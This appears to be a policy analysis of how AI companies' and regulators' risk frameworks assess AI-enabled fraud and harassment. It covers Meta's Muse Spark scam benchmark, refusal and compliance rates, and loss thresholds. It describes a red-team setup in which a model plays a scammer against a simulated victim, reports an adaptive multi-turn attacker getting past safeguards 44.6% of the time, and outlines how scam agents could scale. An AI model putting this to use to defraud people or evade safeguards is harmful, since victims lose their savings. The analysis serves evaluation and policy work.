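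Meta summarises the analysis in a paragraph and gives none of the costs behind it, so outsiders cannot check it. The summary mentions hacking and reconnaissance, whereas the framework emphasises moving money and managing accounts. Charlemagne Labs may have examined all four, but Meta does not rank them.

For hacking, Meta could use its other cybersecurity tests. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 isolated hacking tasks but completed none of ten longer attacks that required moving through several computers. For reconnaissance, Meta suggests that existing tests of web search and general computer use could serve as proxies. Meta's list of cybersecurity tests for Muse Spark includes none for laundering money or running large numbers of accounts, the two capabilities it had chosen as examples for Cyber 3.

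### The social engineering benchmark

Meta's only test designed specifically for fraud measured social engineering. Meta acknowledges that this ability may not be what most directly limits scams, and says it included the test because nobody was yet covering long manipulative conversations. Charlemagne Labs built the benchmark, which has 852 scenarios covering eight kinds of victim, seven kinds of scam and seven actions the scammer wants the victim to take. They include romance scams on vulnerable people and spear phishing attacks on sophisticated targets.

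In each scenario, the model under test plays a scammer who tries to get the victim to click a link, download a file or do something similar. A second AI model plays the victim. It has secret instructions to be sceptical, so the scammer has to explain away its doubts without making claims the victim could disprove. The conversation lasts at most five turns, and the scammer can only write text.

An AI judge then rates the scammer from 0 to 100 on three measures: how believable and human its messages are, how consistent its story is, and how many of the five turns it stays plausible for. The composite score is the geometric mean of the three, which penalises a scammer that writes well but soon gives itself away. For example, a model that scores 80 for both believability and consistency but stays plausible for only one turn gets 20 on the third measure and a composite score of about 50, compared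 with an ordinary average of 60. Models rarely came close to lasting all five turns.

Meta compared Muse Spark with four open-weight models. It could not usefully compare Muse Spark with closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because those models' safeguards caused them to refuse so many of the scenarios. The composite scores exclude scenarios that a model refused, and the compliance rate is the share of scenarios in which it complied.

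| Model, without system safeguards | Composite score | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 57.3 | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0 | 92.3% |
| GLM-5 | 52.5 | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 | 47.2 | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.2 | 100% |

Muse Spark came first, but its lead over Kimi K2.5 is not reliable. A length limit cut off half of Kimi's replies, which may have lowered its score. The tests of the four open-weight models also used an older version of Google's Gemini as victim and judge, while Muse Spark's used a newer one because the older had been retired. Muse Spark also refused almost a third of the scenarios, so its score covers only the rest. If a criminal got around those refusals, the model might do better or worse on the refused scenarios than on the others.

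The benchmark has larger limits as a test of fraud. The composite score does not include whether the victim did what the scammer wanted. A model could score well by staying plausible even if the victim kept refusing, or score poorly for clumsy messages that would have worked on someone lonely or frightened. The simulated victim is also sceptical from the start, whereas real scammers contact many people and drop those who doubt them.

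Five turns also cover very little of a scam that depends on six weeks of daily messages. The benchmark does not test whether a model can remember a grandson's name after a month, manage hundreds of relationships at once or choose the right moment to mention a trading site. The model has no tools, so it cannot open an account or receive a payment. The scores are therefore some evidence of how well a model overcomes suspicion in conversation, but little evidence about agent-run fraud.

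The safeguards around the model affected compliance much more than the choice of model did. Muse Spark alone complied in 68.8% of the scenarios. Inside Meta AI, which adds system-level safeguards, it complied in 0.1% to 0.4%, depending on the mode. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar rates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 13.1%, sometimes after first refusing.

These low rates come from scenarios that involved no special effort to defeat the safeguards. In a separate test of prohibited requests in general, an AI attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. The safeguards would probably stop a casual scammer, but it is less clear whether they would stop an organised scam centre whose staff can spend days looking for a way through.

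### Why Meta found no high risk

Meta concluded that Muse Spark did not present a high risk of enabling Cyber 3, even without system safeguards. The model conversed about as well as, or slightly better than, models that criminals could already use without safeguards. According to Charlemagne Labs' analysis, such a small improvement would not produce the "step change" in the scale of scams that Meta thought a catastrophe would require.

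The conclusion is plausible, because a few extra points on a test of social engineering should not change much if social engineering is not the main bottleneck. But it covers only how much Muse Spark adds to other models, not how dangerous AI-run fraud already is. If every developer compares its new model with the last one, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total grows large. The comparison of Muse Spark's benchmark scores has this problem. Meta's newer wording for the net new criterion avoids it in the choice of which outcomes to list, because the baseline is a world without general-purpose AI.

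Meta also appears to have applied a more demanding standard than the one in its framework. Under the framework, a model is high risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor. A model that could write convincing messages for thousands of scams at very low cost might be a material factor in them without changing the scale of the whole industry. Requiring a step change is defensible, since otherwise almost any fluent model could count as high risk, but Meta doesn't say what score or other measurement would count as a step change.

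Listing fraud still had practical effects. Meta commissioned the study of scam economics to assess Cyber 3 and learned that its most obvious test did not target the largest openings. Under Meta's framework, a high-risk finding would also have blocked the model's release until Meta showed that safeguards had reduced the risk, whereas results on OpenAI's fraud tests had no such effect.

The listing could matter even more for open-weight models. When Meta considers releasing a model for anyone to download, it assumes that criminals may retrain the model to remove its refusals, and it trains the model further in the relevant field to estimate its maximum capability. System safeguards like those in Meta AI would not help once someone had downloaded the model. Muse Spark's 68.8% compliance rate would be more informative than the 0.1% to 0.4%, but it would still understate the compliance of a model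 retrained to comply.

### What changed with Muse Spark 1.1

In July 2026, Meta released an updated model in a form much better suited to agents, because outside developers could connect it to their own software, give it tools and write its standing instructions. In principle, a customer could link it to messaging accounts and a database of targets, which users of the original Meta AI assistant could not do.

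Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again covers Cyber 3 with the Charlemagne Labs benchmark, using the same 852 scenarios and no tools, but the scores are far lower. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5.1, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta describes the composite score in the same way as before, but does not explain the drop from 57.3 or give a score for the original Muse Spark on the new scale.

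The method must have changed. Meta warned in April that scores are comparable only when the maximum number of turns is the same, but a higher limit could hardly explain the drop by itself. The composite is a cube root, so the score for sustained turns would have to fall about 1,400-fold to take a model from 57.3 to 5.1. Counting refusals as zero might explain the closed models' low scores, but it fits Muse Spark 1.1 less well, because Meta says it concentrated its cybersecurity capability tests on a version without refusal training. The description of the results is also confusing, because Meta says it compares the model with open-weight models but shows only closed ones.

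The July score shows at most that Muse Spark 1.1 ranked third of four on a measure Meta has not fully explained, so it is not evidence that the newer model is worse at scams. Meta draws no separate conclusion about Cyber 3 from the score. The April summary of results included a refusal rate for social engineering, but the July summary does not.

Muse Spark 1.1 had improved at hacking, one of the areas where Charlemagne Labs saw larger opportunities for scammers. It solved 92.9% of a standard set of hacking exercises on the first attempt, up from 65.4%, and reproduced 59.0% of known flaws in real software, up from 43.5%. It also completed one of the ten long attacks its predecessor had failed to complete, though only once in 20 attempts. Meta could no longer rule out that the model posed a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards, so it treated the model as high risk and added protections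 before release.

Those results should have led Meta to re-examine Cyber 3. In April, Meta could argue that better conversation alone would not transform scams because AI could help scammers more in other areas. By July the model had advanced in one of those areas and could use tools in its customers' software, yet the only fraud test Meta reported was the conversation test. Meta may have judged that the new protections against hacking would also hinder scammers. But a scammer who needs an agent to open accounts, keep up conversations and move money may never ask it for anything that looks like hacking.

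Meta did report a direct test of whether the model would use tools to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. On a checked subset of AgentHarm, a public benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 complied with 3.4% of harmful requests without system safeguards. The original model had complied with 26.0% in April, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. The result suggests that the newer model would comply with fewer of a scammer's requests. But like OpenAI's fraud tests, it measures refusals rather than capability, so it could not serve as a threshold for Cyber 3.

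Some evidence from real use came in September, when Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found that people who tried to misuse Meta AI for cyberattacks mostly did so in the early stages of an attack, which typically include reconnaissance. This fits the view that AI helps criminals outside the conversation with the victim. But the finding concerns cyberattacks in general, and criminals could have used another model for later steps they expected Meta AI to refuse.

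## The case for assessing fraud and harassment in a category of their own

OpenAI and Meta disagree about large-scale fraud, but both include a harm in their frameworks only if it could be catastrophic. A third view drops that condition. On this view, testers should measure how much each new model could help a scammer, even if a wave of scams will never be comparable to a pandemic. These tests would use different methods or thresholds from those for weapons, or a different body would run them.

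One reason for a separate category is that there is more evidence about fraud than about weapons misuse. In its threat modelling for weapons, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. Fraud happens every day, so testers can ask investigators how real scams work, copy them in a test, and revise the test when criminals change their methods.

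A single threshold makes sense for an event that must not happen even once. Fraud and harassment are already common, so it is more useful to know how much a model would add to them, and a developer can scale its response accordingly.

### Why the UK institute studies fraud

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to putting this view into practice. In February 2025 the UK government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would focus on serious AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

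The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists criminal misuse as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, autonomous systems and science that could help people do harm. This gives crime the same standing as weapons, but with its own methods and partners. The institute chooses what to study by considering whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to find solutions. These considerations don't require the harm to be sudden or irreversible, which was the OpenAI criterion that fraud had the most difficulty meeting. The last consideration, which is absent from the companies' criteria, favours studying fraud because a government body can work with the police more easily than a company can.

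The institute starts from uncertainty about which crimes AI will increase most and what would prevent them. It writes threat models with the Home Office, national security bodies and law enforcement, looking for cases where a model gives criminals significantly more help than the internet or the dark web does. OpenAI applies the same idea of uplift to biological weapons.

In the institute's early tests, staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from auditors, and reworded them to build a large dataset. Another AI model then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only text and single requests, and measured only compliance.

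The later fraud study addressed the last two limits. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that fraud is hard to study from reports alone, because criminals conceal it and reports often omit which model the criminals used. The institute chose to study romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft, partly because these crimes are common. For each, it simulated a non-technical individual, a technically skilled one and an organised group. Law-enforcement experts helped write the marking scheme, which covered whether a criminal could use an answer directly and whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search. The institute found that text models offered limited practical help at the time, but it can repeat the tests as models improve.

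The institute files *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, under societal resilience, its heading for risks that emerge as widely used AI interacts with the economy and society. That heading suits fraud because losses depend on banks and platforms as well as on a model's answers. But none of the paper's three scenarios involves harassment, so it is a better precedent for giving fraud its own category than for creating one that covers both harms.

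### What developers already do outside their frameworks

AI companies already have a second tier of rules and tests for harms outside their catastrophic-risk frameworks. Besides the usage policy for its customers, a company may have a refusal policy that specifies which requests the model should decline. The company then tests whether the model follows this policy and often publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model and its safety tests.

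xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has both tiers in one document. xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, measures behaviour related to malicious use and loss of control. Separately, it assesses dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in three areas: weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Requests for help with fraud most naturally belong under malicious use.

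The refusal policy in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), written for an earlier model, applies when a user shows clear intent to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm, such as violent crime, fraud or hacking. xAI puts further emphasis on weapons and cyberattacks. It requires clear intent because a model has little context and often cannot distinguish malice from curiosity.

That is reasonable for a chatbot but works less well for agent-run fraud, because a criminal can ask for a friendly message, a note of a grandson's name and a new email account in three separate requests, none of which shows clear intent to defraud. xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast answered 8% to 10% of requests on AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks.

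Suppose Grok 4.20 had agreed to half of all requests to commit fraud. xAI would have had good reason to train it further or strengthen its standing instructions. Adding the refusal policy to those instructions had greatly reduced harmful answers from the earlier model. If xAI published the figure, customers and critics could see it. But the figure would measure the model's willingness to help with fraud rather than its skill, so it would not show that the model had reached a dangerous capability in any of the three framework areas.

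Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for release if the model reaches none of the capability levels in the company's framework. A very bad result on fraud could still delay a product under Google's other safety practices, but that decision would fall outside the framework.

This second tier is worth having, but the third view also requires testers to measure capability and the company to state beforehand which results would make it act.

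### The EU's definition of harmful manipulation

A new category would be unnecessary if harmful manipulation already covered fraud and harassment. The most influential definition of harmful manipulation is probably in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory with a model advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" must assess four dangers: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

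The Code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code particularly emphasises multi-turn exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI's definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much the same language.

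A mass romance scam fits most of this. The agent deceives people, adapts to each of them, and keeps going for weeks without their knowing it is an AI. An operator with 30,000 accounts and ten conversations on each would be deceiving 300,000 people at once. That is a large population in the ordinary sense, but the term could also be read more narrowly to mean a public whose shared opinions matter, such as an electorate. The Code's examples of damage, to democratic processes and fundamental rights, suggest the narrower reading.

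A bigger obstacle is the general meaning of systemic risk, which readers of the Code are supposed to consult when in doubt. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. If moderately sized open models already make romance scams far cheaper, as *Cheap Date?* estimated, much of the danger from scam conversations is not specific to the most advanced models. Moving money and managing thousands of accounts may well require a more capable agent, but those abilities are not manipulation.

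It is also doubtful whether the impersonation scam targets a "high-stakes decision-maker". An accounts employee who can approve a large payment does make a high-stakes decision, but if every such employee counted, the phrase would exclude hardly anyone. A criminal who used agents to call thousands of companies would more plausibly be targeting a large population.

Harassment of a single journalist almost certainly falls outside. One journalist is not a large population or, in the relevant sense, a high-stakes decision-maker. She also knows that someone is attacking her, and fear and exhaustion harm her more than any false belief does. The accusations under her articles deceive some readers, but probably not many. A campaign to silence hundreds of journalists before an election would come much closer to qualifying, because it could distort what a whole country reads.

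### What the Code requires beyond its four risks

Signatories also have to look for systemic risks that are not on the list. They start from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include economic security, public mental health, privacy, freedom of expression, and illegal or hateful content, including intimate images shared without consent. Fraud fits under economic security, and harassment under several of the others.

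The companies then consider whether each candidate risk has the three essential features of a systemic risk. They also consider whether the harm grows with the model's reach, moves faster than safeguards can respond, or is hard to reverse, and whether a few people could do disproportionate damage. One operator deceiving 300,000 people would be a strong example of the last.

If a company concludes that fraud is a systemic risk, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting access, adding safeguards and assessing the model again. The company must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do for the four listed risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers do not suit.

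The Code therefore already allows something close to the third view, with a more flexible threshold and a release gate. Its weakness is that the company first judges whether fraud is specific to advanced models, and if it decides that fraud is not, it doesn't have to do any of this work on fraud. The Code also covers few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 would have these duties, while a scammer can use a small model from anyone.

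Civil society groups objected to the third draft, an earlier and weaker version with an appendix of other risks for companies' "potential consideration". In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), they complained that the draft diverged from an international scientific report on AI safety, which had listed scams and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms. The final text requires companies to search for further risks, which answers part of the complaint. But scams being well established can also weaken the case for including them, because a harm that older models already cause is harder to attribute to the newest ones.

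The Code also requires companies to report serious harm after release, normally within 15 days of learning that their model led to it. The harm can be to someone's mental or physical health or to property, so a journalist's breakdown or the loss of a teacher's savings might qualify. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the Commission's AI Office and signatories considered how information on real-world use could complement tests before release. Fraud would suit this approach because victims and banks produce so much of that information.

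### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind's definition depends on what happens "over the course of interactions with the model". *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the level as covering direct interactions between humans and AI. An agent that talks to the retired teacher for six weeks is interacting directly with a human. Google DeepMind considers economic and psychological harm, among other kinds, so lost savings and severe distress could both count if the total were large enough.

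Because of the same wording, Google DeepMind's level can cover the conversation in a scam but not the rest of the operation, and it covers very little harassment. An agent that opens accounts or launders money is not changing anyone's beliefs through conversation. The journalist may never reply to the accounts used to harass her, and the worst damage may come from a letter to her employer.

Google's research offers a template for a fraud assessment. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers compared people's attitudes and choices before and after they either interacted with an AI model or saw material without AI. In some conditions, the researchers explicitly told the model to manipulate. One set of studies used simulated investment decisions, fairly close to those people face on a fake trading site, and another tracked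 which dietary supplements people preferred. A model's success in one area did not predict its success in another. This is a good reason to test fraud directly, since a developer could not safely infer a model's skill at scams from its effect on people's choice of supplements. Google plans to study audio, video and agents next, and a realistic scam test would need all three.

Google DeepMind already treats manipulation somewhat differently from weapons. In its framework, it argues against protecting a manipulative model's weights in ways that would greatly hinder innovation, on the grounds that the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives manipulation its own threat models, capability assessment and external testing. But the tests of coverage and resistance to attack in the report's chapter on misuse safeguards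 concern only cyberattacks and weapons.

The framework's "tracked capability levels" might suit fraud better than its manipulation level does. Google DeepMind introduced them in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches one, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model to outsiders, but the company does not have to write a safety case, the structured argument it requires for severe risks. Tracked levels so far cover weapons and misaligned AI, but the company may add others. A tracked level for agent-run fraud could include laundering and account management as well as persuasion, and the company could add it without anyone having to show that scams are as bad as a biological attack.

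### Who would act on the results

Critics of a separate category can point out that most existing versions of it cannot stop a release. A company under pressure to sell its newest model has little reason to wait because of a result that carries no consequence. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it kept other measures against misuse, but persuasion results could no longer block a release. The UK institute cannot force a company to wait either because, as the chairs of the European Commission's drafting group observed, the institute has no regulation to enforce.

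The usual reply is that an AI developer controls only a small part of what happens in a fraud. Other organisations have chances to stop the romance scam at almost every stage.

| Stage | Who can intervene | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Messaging platform or telecoms firm | Block accounts or numbers that contact strangers in bulk |
| Weeks of conversation | Platform; AI developer, if it hosts the model | Spot the same script in many conversations and close the accounts |
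| Payment | Victim's bank | Question or delay the transfer |
| Moving the money | Receiving banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Freeze the funds |
| After the loss | Police | Trace the money, arrest the operators and warn others |

The developer can intervene at only one point in the fraud, and not at all if the criminal downloads an open-weight model. The UK institute found that such models gave substantially more help once someone had removed their safeguards. A bank can still question a suspicious transfer, whichever model wrote the messages. A release gate at one company might therefore reduce losses less than better payment checks would.

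Developers should still test for these abilities, even though this is a good reason to give banks, platforms and the police much of the responsibility. The developer is usually the first to know what a new model can do. If its tests show that an agent can keep a thousand false relationships going for six weeks, a bank would benefit from learning this before release, whereas a refusal rate in a system card gives the bank almost nothing to act on. The AI Security Institute intends to share its results with government partners so that society can prepare and the police can decide where to put their resources. It also tells developers about gaps in their models' refusals. An assessment can therefore have an effect even if it doesn't determine whether a model is released, provided the results reach people who can use them.

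Institutions other than the AI developer offer much less protection against harassment than against fraud. Banks have no payment to question, and telecoms firms can do little about comments under an article. That leaves mainly the platforms and the police, so any failure by the developer matters more.

For fraud, the reply depends on the other organisations keeping up. If an agent can launder money and replace accounts faster than those organisations can respond, the developer's decision to release it matters more. A separate category could therefore start without a release gate and specify which test results would require one. Evidence that a model can defeat the checks used by banks and platforms would be a better trigger than a high score for persuasive writing.

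## Whether many small losses add up to a catastrophe

The three views disagree first about the size of the harm. Fraud can reach the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only if many separate losses are added together. Whether the total is large enough depends on which losses are counted, how much of the total AI caused, and whether the framework or law in question allows separate losses to be combined.

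### What the official figures count

The United States has two main official totals, and both come from complaints. One comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists just over a million complaints and losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Cyber-enabled fraud, which criminals commit through the internet or other technology, accounts for $17.7 billion of those losses. Investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion and romance scams $929 million. Each complaint has only one crime type, so a case like the retired teacher's, which starts as a friendship and ends on a fake trading site, counts as either a romance scam or an investment scam.

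The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has its own fraud database. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, reports losses of $15.9 billion from 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from more than $12 billion in 2024. The database collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including IC3, so the two totals overlap and should not be added together. Impostor scams, which include the fake finance director, accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026).

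These losses are small only in comparison with a national economy. The FTC (2025) found that about 5% of people aged 60 and over who reported losing money in 2024 had lost more than $100,000, and that they accounted for 68% of the money this age group reported losing. Most of the total therefore came from losses large enough to ruin a retirement, and the rest came from many smaller thefts.

### How much goes unreported

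Most victims never report to the authorities, so every estimate of true losses multiplies the reported figure to account for unreported cases. That multiplier matters more than any other number in this debate.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, multiplies IC3's total by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. Other studies put the rate at 4% or 5%, which the group says would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25. Applied to IC3's figure, that would give roughly $420 billion to $520 billion a year. Estimated American losses are therefore either below OpenAI's bar or well above it, depending on which reporting rate is used.

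This method is flawed because it takes a reporting rate for victims and applies the resulting multiplier to dollars. Suppose 100 people fall for scams. Ten lose $100,000 each and ninety lose $1,000 each, for a true total of $1.09 million. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second report, then 14 of the 100 victims report, which is exactly the Federation's rate. But those 14 lost $509,000, so the right multiplier is about 2.1. Using 7.1 would put the losses at $3.6 million.

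The error could also run the other way, if the people who lose most are the most ashamed and so the least likely to report it. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) features a man who lost $800,000 of retirement savings and has not told most of his family. The FTC does not claim to know which effect is larger. It estimated that fraud cost all consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024. For people aged 60 and over, its estimate for 2025 ranged from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The agency explained that the scale of underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*).

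### Fraud in which AI played a part

These totals cover fraud of every kind, most of it probably run by people. IC3 first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Those losses are less than a two-hundredth of $200 billion, the lowest sensible reading of "hundreds of billions".

The count is a poor measure of what AI did. IC3 applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI, and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote to them. The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The count can also be too high. It would include a fake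 scheme advertised as an AI trading robot even if the criminals used no AI, and the FTC has brought cases against companies that exaggerated how much money their AI products could make.

The label also does not distinguish a cloned voice or a chatbot's email from an operation in which agents do most of the work. There is no official figure for agent-run fraud. The Consumer Federation of America also multiplies the $893 million by 7.1 and says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to its estimate of $148 billion. The $6.3 billion is already part of the $148 billion, because IC3 attaches the AI label to complaints that already have a crime type.

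On present evidence, then, someone who wants to call agent-run fraud a catastrophe has to argue from growth.

### California's single-incident rule

Small losses from separate incidents would not count as a catastrophic risk under California's Senate Bill 53, however large their total. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, sets a much lower threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, requiring more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. But the harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to certain crimes.

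Those crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense", which describes a scam. The legislature evidently considered AI systems that deceive people out of their money and chose to include them.

The single-incident rule then removes nearly all of them. Suppose agents take $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, for a total of $1.5 billion. If each deception is an incident, the largest one is worth $5,000, and the law's figure of $1 billion is 200,000 times higher. Even $500 billion a year in such fraud would not qualify, because the test applies to each incident separately and not to the total.

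A prosecutor might reply that one operator's campaign is itself a single incident. The law does not define "incident", so this argument is open, but the drafting history counts against it. An earlier version of the bill referred to damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A mass romance scam is plainly a scheme, but the enacted law refers only to a "single incident", as does a California State Assembly committee analysis of the amended bill. A court could reasonably infer that the legislature intended the narrower meaning.

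Two other conditions exclude much of what remains. The agents must be acting without human supervision, and an operator who reads their daily summaries and decides which victims to press for money is arguably supervising the agents. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it doesn't apply to a scam centre that runs a smaller open-weight model, regardless of how much the centre steals.

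A few frauds could still qualify, such as an agent tricking a company's treasury staff into making one enormous transfer. Single thefts above $1 billion have occurred, including the $1.5 billion hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea in February 2025. But that was an intrusion, and the rule suits intrusions far better than scams.

A large developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without assessing mass fraud. The duty to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities applies to catastrophic risks as the law defines them, and the duty to report harm within 15 days applies when such a risk has materialised. The definition of catastrophic risk may also last. From January 2027 a state department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover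 "catastrophic risk".

The single-incident rule in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework excludes mass fraud in the same way. The Preparedness Framework has no such rule, and it does not specify the period or number of events over which losses can be added up to reach its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### When one developer's share would cross the thresholds

A rough calculation shows how far apart these thresholds are. Start with the $17.7 billion in cyber-enabled fraud that IC3 recorded for 2025, and suppose that AI agents cause losses to grow to *g* times that amount. The increase is (*g* − 1) × $17.7 billion. A developer is answerable only for the part that its own models caused, so let *s* be its share of the increase:

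attributable loss per year = *s* × (*g* − 1) × $17.7 billion

If losses double and one developer's models account for a fifth of the increase, the attributable loss is $3.5 billion a year. If losses grow tenfold, it is about $32 billion, which meets the Frontier Model Forum's example of tens of billions of dollars but is far below OpenAI's threshold. The table shows how much losses would have to grow to pass each threshold, reading "hundreds of billions" as at least $200 billion. The last column assumes that true losses are 7.1 times reported losses, both now and later.

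| Developer's share of the increase | Growth needed to pass $1 billion | Growth needed to pass $200 billion | Growth needed to pass $200 billion, adjusted for underreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 times | 227 times | 33 times |
| 20% | 1.3 times | 57 times | 9 times |
| 50% | 1.1 times | 24 times | 4 times |

IC3's total losses grew by 26% in 2025. If fraud kept growing at that rate and agents caused all of the growth, a generous assumption in favor of inclusion, a developer with a 20% share would see its share of the losses pass $1 billion in about 13 months. It would pass $200 billion in 17 to 18 years, or in nine to ten with the adjustment for underreporting. If losses doubled every year instead, it would pass $200 billion in about six years, or in about three with the adjustment.

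The $1 billion column shows what SB 53's figure would mean without the single-incident rule. Almost any popular model would cross that threshold after a modest rise in fraud, and by the same reasoning a large bank or a messaging app might too. The rule therefore stops routine misuse from counting as a catastrophe under a low threshold. A legislature that wanted to count aggregate fraud would do better to set a higher figure over a fixed period, such as $50 billion in a year, than to only delete the rule.

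The share *s* is the weakest input. IC3 complaints seldom record which model, if any, produced the messages, and an operation may use one company's model for conversation and a downloaded one for everything else. A developer's own share could also stay below any given threshold while the total from all models far exceeded it. OpenAI avoids this problem when choosing its categories because its criteria cover what frontier AI in general makes possible, but the problem returns when someone has to decide whether a particular release makes matters worse.

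The calculation also covers only the United States. The consultancy BCG cites an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance that scams cost people and businesses worldwide around $442 billion a year. BCG forecasts that once agents can run scams from end to end, the cost of running them could fall by 90% or more and successful scams and fraud could at least double. BCG has an interest in this forecast, because it advises banks and the same article urges them to invest in defences. The article doesn't explain how BCG derived the doubling. If the average loss stayed the same, a doubling would add $442 billion a year, which is above OpenAI's threshold if all AI systems are counted together. A single developer would have to be responsible for 45% of the increase to pass the threshold alone.

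In BCG's numbers, criminals' costs fall by 90% but their successes only double. A 90% fall in costs would let criminals make ten times as many attempts for the same money, so the doubling implies that most of the extra attempts would fail, or that something other than the cost of running a scam would hold the criminals back.

### Whether fraud should be added up like cyberattacks

Supporters of inclusion can argue, without relying on any of these thresholds, that OpenAI should add up the harm from scams because it already does this for cyberattacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The severe harm that OpenAI associates with this level is a change in the balance between attackers and defenders, through automating and scaling "the volume of existing cyberattacks". That volume is the sum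 of many separate crimes, most of them far too small to count as severe on their own.

In 2025, victims reported losing 34 times as much to fraud as to the crimes that the FBI's IC3 classes as cyber threats, namely data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps (hijackings of a victim's phone number). Losses from these cyber threats came to about $518 million. Ransomware, perhaps the most feared of them, accounted for only $32 million.

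OpenAI's research category for autonomous replication is a second precedent for adding up small losses, because it includes illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. It is a weaker precedent because the category triggers no release gate of its own. OpenAI would add up the losses if a model copied itself from server to server and ran a million romance scams, but no category requires it to do so if a criminal restarts the same model every morning to run the same scams.

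One possible answer is that fraud moves money while cyberattacks destroy things. The teacher's savings still exist in someone else's account, but when a hospital's computers stop working, patients lose treatment and nobody gains it. The FBI's ransomware total normally omits such losses, including lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, which explains part of the gap in its figures. The distinction is a fair point about the phrase "economic damage", but it would be a strange basis for a safety policy because it subtracts the thief's gain from the victim's loss. SB 53 takes the more natural view and counts any loss of property.

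A better answer is that cyberattacks are not always independent of one another. One flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations on the same day, and an attack on a power company or a payment system harms people who were never targets. More attacks therefore also raise the chance of an event much worse than the average. Scams are more like car accidents. Each has its own victim, and the yearly total is fairly predictable. A framework concerned with extreme events has good reason to treat cyberattacks and scams differently.

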